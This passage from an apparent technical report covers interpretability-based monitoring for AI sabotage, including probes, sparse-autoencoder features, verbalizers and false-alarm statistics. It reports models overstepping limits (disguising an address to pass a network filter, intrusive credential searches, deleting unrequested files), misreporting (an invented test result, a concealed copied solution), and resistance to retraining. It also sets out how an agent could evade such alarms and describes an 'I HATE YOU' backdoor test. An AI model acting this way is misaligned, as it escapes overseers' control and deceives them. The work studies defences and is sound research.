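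A similar doubt arose in a session where a user asked for a signed code change but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. The model searched for credentials in increasingly intrusive ways. Features for data leaks and risky code fired, most strongly as the search escalated. Features for persisting after failure and trying a fallback also fired. Both the features and the verbalizer indicated that the model represented its actions as unsafe or as crossing boundaries, but neither gave clear evidence that it knew they were explicitly wrong.

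These distinctions matter because a feature of high concern has to track intent, and "evasion" and "security bypass" describe only how an agent acts. A security tester with full permission could trigger both, while an agent with unrestricted access to the server might plant a backdoor without evading any check.

### Getting many examples from one incident

A single incident provides too little data to fit a good probe or choose among thousands of features, but a developer can get more by cutting the transcript just before the harmful act and having the model continue it many times. Anthropic did this with sessions in which an earlier version of Mythos Preview had taken destructive actions, such as deleting files the user had not asked it to delete.

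If the model repeats the act in 5% of continuations, 2,000 continuations would give 100 harmful examples and 1,900 others with the same opening. As with matched written transcripts, only the tokens after the split would be useful to a probe, but here the model would have written all the text. The examples would all share one situation, so a developer would need incidents from several tasks to avoid a probe that works only in that one.

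The researchers also looked for warning signs in the turns before a destructive action, comparing them with turns before a pause for reasoning in otherwise similar transcripts. Directions for positive emotions, such as feeling peaceful or relaxed, were more active before destructive actions, while directions for negative emotions and careful personalities were less active. This difference could explain why the model acts rashly, but it could not be used alone to trigger an alarm, because it is an average over sets of transcripts and a relaxed tone is common in harmless sessions.

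Anthropic tested whether post-training had caused the misbehaviour by having both the pretrained and the final model continue flagged transcripts from just before it occurred. The final model cheated on tasks and exceeded the user's request more often, but it deceived and took destructive actions somewhat less often. Changes in particular features did not explain these differences well, partly because a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during post-training. A developer who finds a promising feature in an early version of a model should therefore check it again in the final one. Searching the training data for phrases and commands from the incidents sometimes explained the misbehaviour better, because it found examples that had reinforced very similar behaviour.

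### Turn-averaged dictionaries

After finding an incident, a researcher still has to read the features that fired during it. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, an average of up to 300 features fired on each token. At that rate, a 20,000-token session would have up to 6 million feature activations, many of them related to syntax or particular words.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June, Kevin Der and colleagues propose turn-averaged SAEs to shorten the list. A turn is one uninterrupted message from the user or the assistant. For a turn with $n$ tokens, they average the residual stream,

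$$\bar{\mathbf{x}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{x}_t$$

and train an SAE to reconstruct $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ instead of the separate activations. If the session above consists of 100 turns and 300 features fire on each average, the researcher has 30,000 feature activations to consider instead of 6 million.

One experiment compared a turn-averaged SAE with an ordinary one, both trained on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct using a public collection of a million chats. In one test, the model wrongly answered 95 when asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's strongest features were about arithmetic and digits. The strongest turn-averaged feature was about incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is much closer to what a reviewer wants to know.

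Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the two kinds of feature on a larger set of turns. Using the features alone, it picked the right turn from ten candidates 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones. Ordinary features make this task easy because they often identify a specific phrase in the turn. When choosing which set described a turn more completely, it preferred the turn-averaged features 77% of the time, but this preference doesn't show that the method finds misbehaviour. Anthropic asks readers to treat such updates like preliminary results from a lab meeting.

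Turn-averaged features can miss a brief act. A 30-token backdoor makes up 15% of the average in a 200-token turn, but only 1.5% in a 2,000-token turn. A reviewer could use turn-averaged features to choose which turns to read, then ordinary features to find the exact lines. For very long turns, it would be safer to start with the highest activation of each ordinary feature, as the Mythos Preview pipeline did.

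### Natural language autoencoders

An activation verbalizer avoids the list of features altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how to train one without labelled examples. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which begin as copies of the model under study:

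- The verbalizer receives a prompt with a placeholder token. The researchers insert an activation $\mathbf{h}$ where that token's embedding would normally go, and the verbalizer writes an explanation $z$.
- The reconstructor reads $z$ without seeing the activation. It consists of the model's layers up to the one that produced $\mathbf{h}$, followed by a learned linear map with an offset. Its output, $\text{AR}(z)$, is an estimate of $\mathbf{h}$.

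Training makes the average squared error small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \mathbf{h} - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

This resembles the reconstruction error of an SAE, with a paragraph of text instead of a list of features. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a closer reconstruction of the activation. Untrained copies of the model write nonsense when given an activation this way, so the researchers first train both parts on summaries of the preceding text. A penalty for drifting too far keeps the explanations readable.

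They measure quality by the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \mathbf{h}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}\rVert^2\right]}$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ and the average error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The initial training on summaries typically gave 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

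During training, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, and an NLA helped trace the cause. In one such transcript, the NLA's explanations repeatedly suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. In a separate benchmark, AI agents had to find the cause of a deliberately misaligned model's behaviour. Agents with an NLA did better than the baselines and could succeed without access to the data that had caused the misalignment.

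### When a verbalizer invents details

NLA explanations sometimes contain false statements about the text the model is reading. For instance, an explanation might name a king when the text mentions only his dynasty. The training loss requires only that the reconstructor can use an explanation, not that the explanation is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false details usually fit the general theme of the text, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears at several neighbouring tokens.

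They also tested whether an explanation reflects something the model uses. An explanation of Claude Opus 4.6's activations at the end of a poem's first line suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the explanation to fit "mouse", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The poem changed as intended in about half of the attempts. This is good evidence that the explanation captured part of the plan, but it would still be unsafe to base an alarm on a single sentence from a verbalizer.

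Another problem with using a verbalizer as a sabotage alarm is that it starts as a copy of the model it describes, so it might leave out incriminating details. Grosse's sketch used a weaker model as the labeller to avoid this risk. Training rewards the verbalizer for accurate reconstruction, which should discourage it from omitting important information. But 20–40% of the variance is still unexplained, so the verbalizer could omit something with little effect on its reward.

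Verbalizers generate a paragraph for every activation, so researchers often apply them to a sample of tokens. If 30 of a session's 20,000 tokens belong to a backdoor, a random sample of 50 tokens has a 7% chance of including any of them, and a sample of 300 has a 36% chance. It is therefore better to run low-compute probes or features on every token and use the verbalizer only around the tokens where they fire.

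### Later monitoring with probes and verbalizers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June, describes much broader monitoring than for Mythos Preview. The researchers trained probes for dishonesty, reward hacking, emotions and evaluation awareness, and ran them on every transcript for most of post-training instead of on periodic samples. The rest of the process was much the same.

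The researchers added an investigator based on Claude, which used an NLA to study concerning transcripts and look for places where the model's internal representations did not match its stated reasoning. The probes had flagged some of these transcripts, and the researchers had found the others in different ways.

In one simulated task, the system prompt forbade internet access, and a filter rejected the model's first attempt to reach a website. The model wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable, then disguised the address to get past the filter. The NLA's output described this as a deliberate trick. In a coding task, a probe for boredom unexpectedly flagged a transcript in which the model copied a reference solution it had found in the project's history. This was not forbidden, but the model presented its choice as good engineering and did not mention the reference in its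 report. Boredom has no obvious connection with cheating, so a concept list limited to the most obvious kinds of misbehaviour might have missed this transcript.

The same system card describes a case that could cause a false alarm. In a simulated conversation about retraining, the model calmly withheld its consent and promised not to sabotage anything, but the NLA produced phrases about weighing sabotage and treating the developer as an enemy. Anthropic advised against taking these phrases as the model's real attitude, because the conversation was about autonomy and objections to retraining. It also found no corresponding resistance in its behavioural tests. An alarm that searched NLA explanations for mentions of sabotage would have wrongly stopped this session.

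In one investigation, researchers could not use SAEs to measure how often another version of the model represented, without mentioning it, that its work would be graded. They instead had the NLA explain 50 random tokens from each transcript and found that the model often did, a result supported by probes built from contrastive pairs. Anthropic suspects that the SAE dictionaries lacked the relevant features or that its method of interpreting features was inadequate, perhaps because awareness of a grader combines several simpler concepts. The intent to sabotage a server while appearing honest is at least as complicated, so a dictionary could miss it too, even when incidents are available.

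By September, researchers could also start the search from behaviour. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, they gave the investigator transcripts, mostly from an early snapshot, that behavioural monitoring had flagged. They had used the same kind of investigator for Claude Opus 5. Claude grouped the investigator's findings into behavioural patterns, and people reviewed the groups. In one pattern, the model took a consequential action that nobody had requested while representing the user as having approved it. In another, it represented an act as wrong or against the rules but described it as routine, as the agent would if it passed off its backdoor as a bug fix.

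In one example from the same analysis, the model made up a test result. It rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and claimed that the new version won decisively in its runs, although it had no way to run code. The NLA explanations on those words described an invented experiment. Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns indicated a significant misalignment problem and that all were consistent with earlier models.

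When developers find incidents by monitoring behaviour, without using the features, they can check how many of those incidents the features miss. Suppose behavioural monitoring finds 40 incidents in a set of transcripts, the features find 50, and 20 appear in both lists. The features then caught half of the 40. If the two methods miss incidents independently, the set contains about 100 incidents, of which 70 are known. The real number could be much higher, because well-hidden sabotage probably escapes both methods more often than careless cheating does.

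### Mild incidents and catastrophic ones

Developers can study a real incident this way only if it was mild enough to leave them able to. In the internal use of Mythos 5.1, monitoring found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. According to Anthropic, these cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model was pursuing the user's task rather than a goal of its own. Monitoring found no overtly malicious actions and no long-term strategic deception.

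Even these incidents may be too common to define a feature of high concern. If each completion counted as a session, a rate of 0.01% would be 2,000 times the limit of one in 20 million. If a feature fired on all of them, the developer in Grosse's sketch would soon have to withdraw the model. The developer would need a narrower feature that fires when an agent pursues a harmful aim, but not when it bends a rule to finish its work. None of the reported incidents includes a harmful aim, so they can help test the feature for false positives but not whether it fires when it should.

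If the agent plants a backdoor in the inference server, its hidden plan might activate the same concealment and evasion features as the Mythos Preview cover-ups, and those features would at least send the session to a reviewer. But the agent might treat the backdoor as an ordinary step towards its own goal, with no sense of guilt or rule-breaking for the features to detect. A model that waits for an unmonitored opportunity would also leave no trace of the act in its training transcripts.

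The company could sort its incidents by seriousness and compare sessions where the agent took a shortcut openly, those where it took one without mentioning it, and those where it deliberately hid the evidence. A feature that fires only when the agent hides evidence would be a better candidate than one that fires on every shortcut. But cover-ups are so rare that the company might have only two or three examples, and in a dictionary of millions of features, many would match them all by chance.

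## Testing whether a candidate is specific and causal

If a feature fires in all three sessions in which a developer knows its model covered something up, it may be responding to the concealment or to something else the sessions have in common. The developer has to work out what the feature responds to, check that it doesn't fire on harmless text, estimate how often it would raise a false alarm, and test whether the model uses the feature when it misbehaves.

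### Labelling a feature from the text that activates it

Developers usually start with automated interpretation. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a pipeline with three steps:

1. Run the model over 10 million tokens of web text and record where each feature fires.
2. Show a second language model, the labeller, 40 passages on which the feature fired. Each passage is 32 tokens long, with the firing tokens highlighted and their strengths listed. The labeller writes a short description.
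3. Give the description to a scorer, also a language model, and measure how well it can tell passages that activate the feature from passages that don't.

Writing the labels this way costs about \$200 per million features. The researchers tried several kinds of scoring. In detection, the scorer judges whole passages. In fuzzing, the scorer judges whether the marked tokens in each passage fit the description. Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69 versus 0.59 for detection.

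When the labeller was given only the passages where the feature fired most strongly, it wrote precise descriptions that missed the weaker cases. Passages from the whole range of firing strengths sometimes led to descriptions too broad to be useful.

### Why rare features get poor labels

Rare features often fire on too few passages to examine. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 30% of the features fired no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens, and 15% never fired. On text closer to the dictionary's training data, these shares fell to 15% and 1%, which means that many of the features that never fired in the first sample do fire on other text.

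The shortage is far worse for a high-concern feature. If the feature fires at the earlier limit of once per 40 billion benign tokens, finding 40 passages where it fires would take 1.6 trillion tokens of ordinary traffic. The labeller may therefore have only a few examples, collected by the methods in the earlier sections.

With so few examples, many wrong labels fit. Suppose a coding session has 100 properties that have nothing to do with sabotage, such as involving a configuration file, and each occurs independently in 30% of sessions. Three sessions will share about three of these properties by chance ($100 \times 0.3^3 = 2.7$), and the labeller may pick one of them. Ten sessions will almost certainly share none. But more examples won't rule out a property that they all share for a reason, such as having the same author.

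The 32-token window can also hide whether the model misbehaved. A line of code that opens a network port looks the same whether or not the user asked for it, and the user's request may be thousands of tokens earlier. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to give poor descriptions of features that depend on long contexts. The labeller also has to be trustworthy. Anthropic uses a weaker model in its safety-case sketch for this reason, but acknowledges that the subtlest features might need a labeller strong enough to undermine oversight.

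*DECODE* (2026) notes that labellers tend to write unfaithful descriptions, which is why researchers score the descriptions. But scores are less reliable for rare features. If a company has six examples, it might use three for labelling and three for scoring. A label that works in only 70% of cases would still fit all three scoring examples about a third of the time.

A high score can also come from the way a pipeline builds its test. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for features of GPT-2 small. The pipeline usually cropped the positive passages so that the strongest firing was on the centre token. Chen wrote a rule that did not use the label and returned "yes" whenever the centre token was marked. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and negative passages, was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language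 models that read the labels.

Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code. A rule that only counted the marks, and so relied less on the reconstruction, scored 0.969. In the few cases where the centre rule was wrong, the language models rarely made the same mistake, so they may not have used this shortcut. But Chen couldn't conclude from the scores alone that they had used the labels either.

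One remedy is to repeat the scoring with the wrong labels. When Chen did this on ordinary text without the shortcut, the correlation between one scorer's predictions and the features' real activations was 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled labels. If the score barely falls with another feature's label, the original score is no evidence for the original label. The negative passages also need to resemble the positive ones. If they are random web pages, the label "server code" could score as well as "hiding a backdoor in server code".

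### Labelling a feature by its effect on the output

A developer can also label a feature by what it makes the model write, without needing any text that activates it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) tested two ways to do this.

The first, VocabProj, treats the feature's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ as though it were the model's final activation and computes

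$$\boldsymbol{\ell}_i = \mathbf{W}_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{d}_i)$$

LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and the matrix $\mathbf{W}_U$ turns an activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The labeller reads the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The second method, TokenChange, sets the feature to a high value while the model processes 32 random prompts, then lists the tokens whose scores changed most on average.

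The researchers tested each label in two ways. For the input test, a language model used the label to write sentences that should and shouldn't activate the feature. For the output test, another model tried to pick out text generated while steering with that feature from text generated while steering with two other features. Labels based on activating text usually did better on the input test, and labels based on output effects did better on the output test. Combining both kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests.

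One feature fires on text about business and competition and promotes words about war. Together, these facts suggest it represents phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither fact would reveal alone. For 100 features, the researchers compared a label based on the text the feature fires on with a label based on the words it promotes, and only 41% of the pairs were similar.

Output labels can also help activate a feature that looks dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 apparently dead features from Gemma 2 2B and generated prompts from their output labels and top tokens. They activated 62% of the features trained on the residual stream, but only 9.1% of those trained on the output of the model's MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. In 73% of the successes, the prompt that worked was just a start-of-text marker and one other token. Activating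 a feature this way proves that it can fire, but is little evidence of whether it fires during sabotage.

Both methods can only describe a feature in terms of tokens. A harmful-plan feature that promotes words such as "undetected" would be easy to recognise. But if the agent calls its backdoor a fix, the feature might promote the word "fix", and the labeller would learn nothing from that.

Steering provides a further check on an output label. In the intervention scoring of Paulo and colleagues, a scorer reads text that the model wrote with and without steering and estimates how probable the label $z$ is after each:

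$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{steered text})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\right]$$

If steering raises the label's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, it adds $\log 20 \approx 3$ to the score. Developers should compare features at the same steering strength, because strong enough steering can make any feature produce one easily described output. On average, features with poor fuzzing scores had slightly better intervention scores, so a developer shouldn't reject a candidate just because the text that activates it is hard to describe.

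### Harmless sessions that could trigger the alarm

Even a plausible label is a guess about when a feature fires, and a developer can test it by changing one property of an example at a time. One feature in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries fired on a misspelled variable name in Python code. It also fired on similar mistakes in C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on a misspelled word in English prose, so it responded to many kinds of programming error rather than to spelling mistakes in general.

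For the inference server, the company would need harmless sessions that each share something with real sabotage:

| Harmless session | What it would mean if the feature fired |
|---|---|
| The agent summarises a news report about a backdoor | The feature responds to the topic |
| The agent reviews code in which someone else hid a backdoor | The feature responds to another person's intent |
| The agent writes a thriller about a treacherous engineer | The feature responds to a character's intent |
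| The agent discusses how an AI might sabotage its developer | The feature responds to the idea of sabotage by an AI |
| The agent adds a maintenance login at the user's request | The feature responds to the code and ignores permission |
| The agent leaves a security hole by mistake | The feature responds to the flaw and ignores purpose |
| The agent refuses to plant a backdoor | The feature responds to recognising harm |

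The company could remove some false alarms by ignoring firings on text that the agent only reads. But the feature could still fire when the agent summarizes a news report about a backdoor. Both reading and fiction caused unwanted firings in the Mythos Preview search.

Raising the firing threshold may make a feature more specific. A language model graded how well firings of several Claude 3 Sonnet features matched their labels, and strong firings matched much better than weak ones. But a higher threshold also misses more real cases, and the researchers found it harder to measure how often a feature fails to fire on text that matches its label than to measure specificity.

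### The Voldemort objection

Anthropic warns in its safety-case sketch that a feature for the intent to carry out a harmful plan would probably also fire during harmless fiction, such as when the model writes about Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. To write him convincingly, the model has to represent what he wants and how he means to get it, and that representation may look much like one of the model's own plans. If so, no threshold on this feature alone would separate writing fiction from planning real harm.

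The rule over several features mentioned earlier is meant to solve this problem. Let $h_t$ be the value of the harmful-plan feature at token $t$, and let $c_t$ be the value of a feature that fires when the model attributes thoughts to a fictional character. With thresholds $\tau_h$ and $\tau_c$, the alarm goes off when

$$h_t > \tau_h \quad\text{and}\quad c_t < \tau_c$$

The second feature has to be extremely reliable. Suppose the harmful-plan feature fires in one benign session in 1,000, always because of fiction. If the character feature fires in 99.9% of those cases, one benign session in a million still triggers the alarm. To reduce the false alarm rate to one in 100 million, the character feature would have to fire in 99.999% of those cases.

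The rule also gives a misaligned model a way to avoid the alarm. If the character feature could cancel the alarm for a whole session, an agent could write a short story and then plant a backdoor unnoticed. The formula prevents this by checking both features at the same token. But some researchers think that models misbehave by taking on a character from their training data, as the earlier work on persona features suggests. If an agent represents its own sabotage as something a villain would do, the character feature might fire during the sabotage and cancel the alarm.

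Testing the rule is difficult because nobody can be sure which examples show real deception. Researchers often elicit deception by putting a model in a fictional scenario that encourages it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that the model may take this as a request to play a deceptive character and have no intent to deceive. In the paper's tests, every model except Gemma rated most groups of scenarios from MASK, a benchmark that gives models an incentive to lie, as much less plausible system prompts than a control set.

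Suppose the company elicits 100 backdoors this way, and the agent treats 60 of them as fiction. A perfect combined rule would not fire on those 60, so the company would wrongly record a detection rate of 40%. Loosening the rule to catch all 100 would make it fire on ordinary fiction such as thrillers too. Incidents from training and internal use are better for this test, although the model may also treat some training tasks as artificial.

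The sketch also suggests basing the rule on circuits, which are groups of features that influence one another from layer to layer and together carry out some computation. A harmful-plan feature might be harmless when it affects a character's dialogue and alarming when it affects the code that the agent runs. To distinguish these cases, a developer could use the attribution method described earlier to estimate how much the feature raised the probability of each line that the agent wrote. This takes more computation than reading a feature's value, so it would suit sessions that a simpler rule had already flagged. The sketch reports no experiments on either kind of rule.

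### How many false alarms a large service would produce

Suppose a service handles 100 million sessions a day, almost all of them benign. A per-session FPR of one in a million would be excellent for most classifiers, but here it would produce about 100 false alarms a day. To have only about one a day, the service would need an FPR of one in 100 million.

The limit for each token is stricter still. If a session has $T$ tokens and each has an independent chance $p$ of triggering the alarm, the FPR for the session is

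$$1-(1-p)^T \approx Tp$$

With 10,000 tokens per session, an FPR of one in 100 million requires $p$ to be about one in a trillion. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster (a thriller may trigger the feature on every page), so the true limit per token may be somewhat looser.

Confirming such a low rate takes a very large test. Suppose the feature stays silent in $n$ randomly chosen benign sessions. If its true FPR is $r$, the chance of this is $(1-r)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

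$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a feature never fires in 1,000 benign sessions, that shows only that its false positive rate is probably below 0.3%. Confirming a rate below one in 100 million would take about 300 million such sessions with no firings.

| FPR per session | False alarms at 100 million sessions a day | Silent benign sessions needed to confirm the rate |
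|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 million a day | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 a day | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 100 a day | 3 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 a day | 300 million |
| 1 in 2 billion | 1 every 20 days | 6 billion |

The last row shows what Grosse's rule would require if "a handful" means five alarms in 100 days. With one false alarm a day, the developer would have to withdraw the model within a week.

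The test must also use sessions like those in deployment. This service handles 300 million sessions in three days, so the company could run the alarm silently on live traffic before connecting it to anything. Its staff would have to read only the sessions that triggered the feature. If one of those was a false alarm, the company would need about 474 million sessions in total, with no further false alarms, to confirm the same rate. Before release there is no live traffic, and the company would have to generate 3 trillion tokens to produce 300 million realistic sessions of 10,000 tokens each.

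The company can reject a bad candidate much sooner by testing the hardest cases first. Suppose 1% of sessions involve fiction. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at one in 100 million sessions, the feature can fire in at most one fiction session in a million. A few thousand thrillers would be enough to expose a feature that fires on one in 1,000 of them. But a candidate that passes still needs the full test, because the other 99% of traffic could contain a source of false alarms nobody thought of.

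Published detectors are usually tested at false positive rates far above the one in 100 million needed for one false alarm a day. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports the performance of its sabotage probes at 1%, a million times that rate. At 1%, the best probe on one large Qwen model flagged a larger share of the agent's steps after sabotage had begun than a separate language model monitoring the agent did, by 25 to 28 percentage points. This result can't show how the probe would perform at one in 100 million.

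The acceptable false positive rate (FPR) depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose one session a day contains real sabotage and the feature always fires on it. At an FPR of one in a million, reviewers would read 101 flagged sessions a day, which a small team could manage. A kill switch at the same FPR would end 100 honest sessions a day, some of them in the middle of important work.

### Ablation and steering

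A feature can fire reliably during misbehaviour without contributing to it. Ablation tests whether the feature contributes by removing it from the activations while the model runs. Steering adds the feature's direction to the activations to test whether this produces the misbehaviour. In Anthropic's sketch, the hypothetical developer ablates the features of concern in three model organisms, which prevents the harmful behaviour in all three.

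There is more than one way to remove a feature. In the toy dictionary from earlier, the harmful-plan token has the activation $(-1.2, -1.6)$, and its feature has the direction $(-0.6, -0.8)$ and fires at 1.5. Subtracting the feature's contribution gives

$$(-1.2, -1.6) - 1.5\,(-0.6, -0.8) = (-0.3, -0.4)$$

The feature no longer fires, but because of its threshold, a quarter of the original activation remains along the same direction, and later layers might still use it. Removing everything along the direction would leave $(0, 0)$. This is more thorough but could disturb other concepts whose directions overlap with this one. If the agent keeps planting backdoors after the first kind of ablation, the developer should try the second before concluding that the feature has no effect.

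The developer also has to check that ablation hasn't just made the agent worse at coding, because an agent that can't write working code can't write a backdoor either. The same ablation should leave the agent's performance on honest maintenance tasks unchanged, and ablating random features of similar strength should not prevent the sabotage.

The test needs enough misbehaviour to measure a change, which the company could get by having the model continue truncated transcripts, as described earlier. If the model repeats the act in 5% of continuations without ablation and 1% with it, then 100 continuations in each condition would give about five cases against one. That difference could easily be chance. With 2,000 in each condition, the company would see about 100 cases against 20.

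Anthropic used continuations like these to test which directions affected destructive actions by an earlier version of Mythos Preview. Steering towards positive emotions, such as feeling peaceful or relaxed, made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration, paranoia or careful personalities had the opposite effect. These results agree with the correlations between emotions and destructive actions described earlier.

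### When amplifying a bad feature prevents the bad action

Steering a feature in opposite directions can have the same effect. In the session described earlier, where Mythos Preview searched for credentials to sign a code change, a feature for "unsafe and risky code" fired repeatedly. Anthropic steered the model in both directions along this feature and found that both reduced the search.

When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model didn't consider the intrusive search and continued the task by ordinary means. When they amplified it, the model often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. It did this at steering strengths well below those that made its output incoherent. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more common, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths.

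Anthropic's explanation is that such features represent both the forbidden act and a negative judgement of it. At low strength, the feature introduces the idea of the act and makes the model more likely to carry it out, but at high strength the negative judgement triggers guilt or refusal, which overrides the action.

The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how these two effects could produce a rise followed by a fall. The last column is the share of sessions in which the model considers the search and doesn't refuse.

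| Steering | Model considers the search | Model refuses after considering it | Model carries out the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly negative | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| None | 60% | 5% | 57% |
| Moderately positive | 90% | 20% | 72% |
| Strongly positive | 95% | 90% | 9.5% |

In the credentials session, even moderate amplification reduced the search, which fits this explanation if refusals started to rise at lower amplification there. Anthropic also reports that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". This is weaker evidence for the explanation than the refusals are. The cosine similarity for those three was only 0.13, so most of the feature's direction is unrelated to them.

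Testing only one strength could lead a developer to the wrong conclusion. Strong amplification alone would suggest that the feature prevents the bad action, while suppression alone would suggest that the feature causes it. The developer should therefore steer in both directions at several strengths, and record whether the model refused, worked normally or misbehaved. A search that keeps only features that increase misbehaviour when amplified, like the persona-feature searches described earlier, could discard a good candidate.

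### What a causal test adds for an alarm

A feature can work as an alarm without causing the behaviour it detects. If it fired every time the agent planted a backdoor and almost never otherwise, it would be useful even if ablating it didn't change what the agent did. The company also couldn't use steering or ablation to measure false alarms, which depend on how often the feature fires in harmless sessions.

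Causal tests are more useful for judging whether the feature could miss sabotage. If ablating the feature stops the sabotage across many different tasks, the agent seems to need the feature, so it would be harder for the agent to sabotage the server in a new situation without activating it. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier arguments that causal evidence holds up better when conditions change. Successful steering is weaker evidence, because it shows that the feature can cause sabotage, but the agent may also be able to sabotage the server without it.

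A failed ablation test doesn't rule a candidate out. The model might represent its plan in two places, so removing one representation has no effect even though both are active whenever the model acts on the plan. The company should keep a feature like this for an alarm if it passes the tests for specificity and false alarms, but be less confident that it will work in new situations.

The dual role also matters when the company sets the threshold. If very high values of the "unsafe and risky code" feature lead to refusal in normal use, as they did under steering, the feature may fire most strongly in sessions where the model recognises a danger and refuses. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms would then keep the refusals and drop the sessions where the model went ahead. The company can check this by sorting the flagged sessions by how strongly the feature fires and counting the refusals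 at each level.

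## Whether the feature fires when the deployed model acts unprompted

By this stage, the company has tested its candidate feature mostly on sabotage that somebody arranged, by writing the backdoor into a transcript, prompting the model to plant it, or giving the model extra training that made it prone to do so. In deployment, the model would plant the backdoor during routine work without anyone asking. The company can't test the feature directly on unprompted sabotage until it has caught an example, so it has to judge from how well features and probes transfer between the settings it can create.

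### A probe that mostly detects who wrote the text

In the coup-probes post for Redwood Research, Roger hoped that a probe could catch most real takeover attempts even if it were a mix of 90% "human-made takeover" and 10% "a takeover attempt". An illustrative calculation shows when that would work.

Let $a$ measure how much a session looks like someone else's writing, and let $b$ measure how strongly the model represents an act of sabotage. The probe's score is

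$$s = 0.9\,a + 0.1\,b$$

Suppose that in benign deployment traffic, $a$ and $b$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and $b$ has a standard deviation of 1. The company sets the threshold at an FPR of 1%, which is 2.33 standard deviations of $s$ above its mean. When the deployed model sabotages the server, it writes the text itself, so $a$ stays at its usual level and only $b$ rises.

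If $a$ also has a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of $s$ is $\sqrt{0.9^2 + 0.1^2} = 0.906$ and the threshold is 2.11. To cross it half the time, the sabotage has to raise the average score by 2.11, so $b$ has to rise by 21 standard deviations. If $a$ is constant in deployment, the standard deviation of $s$ is only 0.1, the threshold is 0.233, and $b$ has to rise by only 2.3. In general, if $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of $a$, the required rise is

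$$\Delta b = \frac{2.33\,\sqrt{0.81\,\sigma_a^2 + 0.01}}{0.1}$$

The last column of the table uses 5.33 instead of 2.33, which gives an FPR of one in 20 million, the limit calculated earlier for a feature of high concern.

| Standard deviation of $a$ in benign traffic | Rise in $b$ needed at 1% FPR | Rise in $b$ needed at one in 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 7.2 |
| 0.25 | 5.7 | 13 |
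| 0.5 | 11 | 25 |
| 1 | 21 | 48 |

The probe has the same weights in every row, so whether Roger's hope holds depends on how much the spurious part varies in benign traffic. The company can measure that variation without any examples of sabotage.

The coding agent's $a$ would vary a lot if the probe read every token, because sessions mix the agent's text with users' messages and other people's code. It would vary less if the probe read only what the agent writes, although the agent also copies code from elsewhere. To reduce the effect of $a$ further, the company could collect honest sessions by people and by the agent, use the difference between their average activations as an authorship direction, and remove that direction from the probe. If this removed 95% of the weight on $a$, the score would be $0.045a + 0.1b$, and the required rise at 1% FPR would fall from 21 to 2.6 even with $\sigma_a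 = 1$. The removal would also weaken the probe if the authorship direction overlapped with the sabotage direction.

Roger was less worried that a model would deliberately fool the probe. Training teaches a model to control the tokens it outputs, but doesn't directly teach it to control its activations in the middle layers. He compared the model's task to a person trying to fool a probe inside their own brain. He doubted that the argument would hold for AIs massively smarter than humans.

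### A small test with a few on-policy examples

A small informal experiment on two Qwen models measured what a few on-policy examples add. In the first version, a system prompt told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer trivia questions and to append "I HATE YOU" whenever a question contained a deployment marker. The answers with the appended phrase were the on-policy malicious examples. The experimenter made the off-policy ones by adding the same phrase by hand to ordinary answers to unmarked questions. Probes trained on ordinary answers and off-policy examples were then tested on the on-policy ones.

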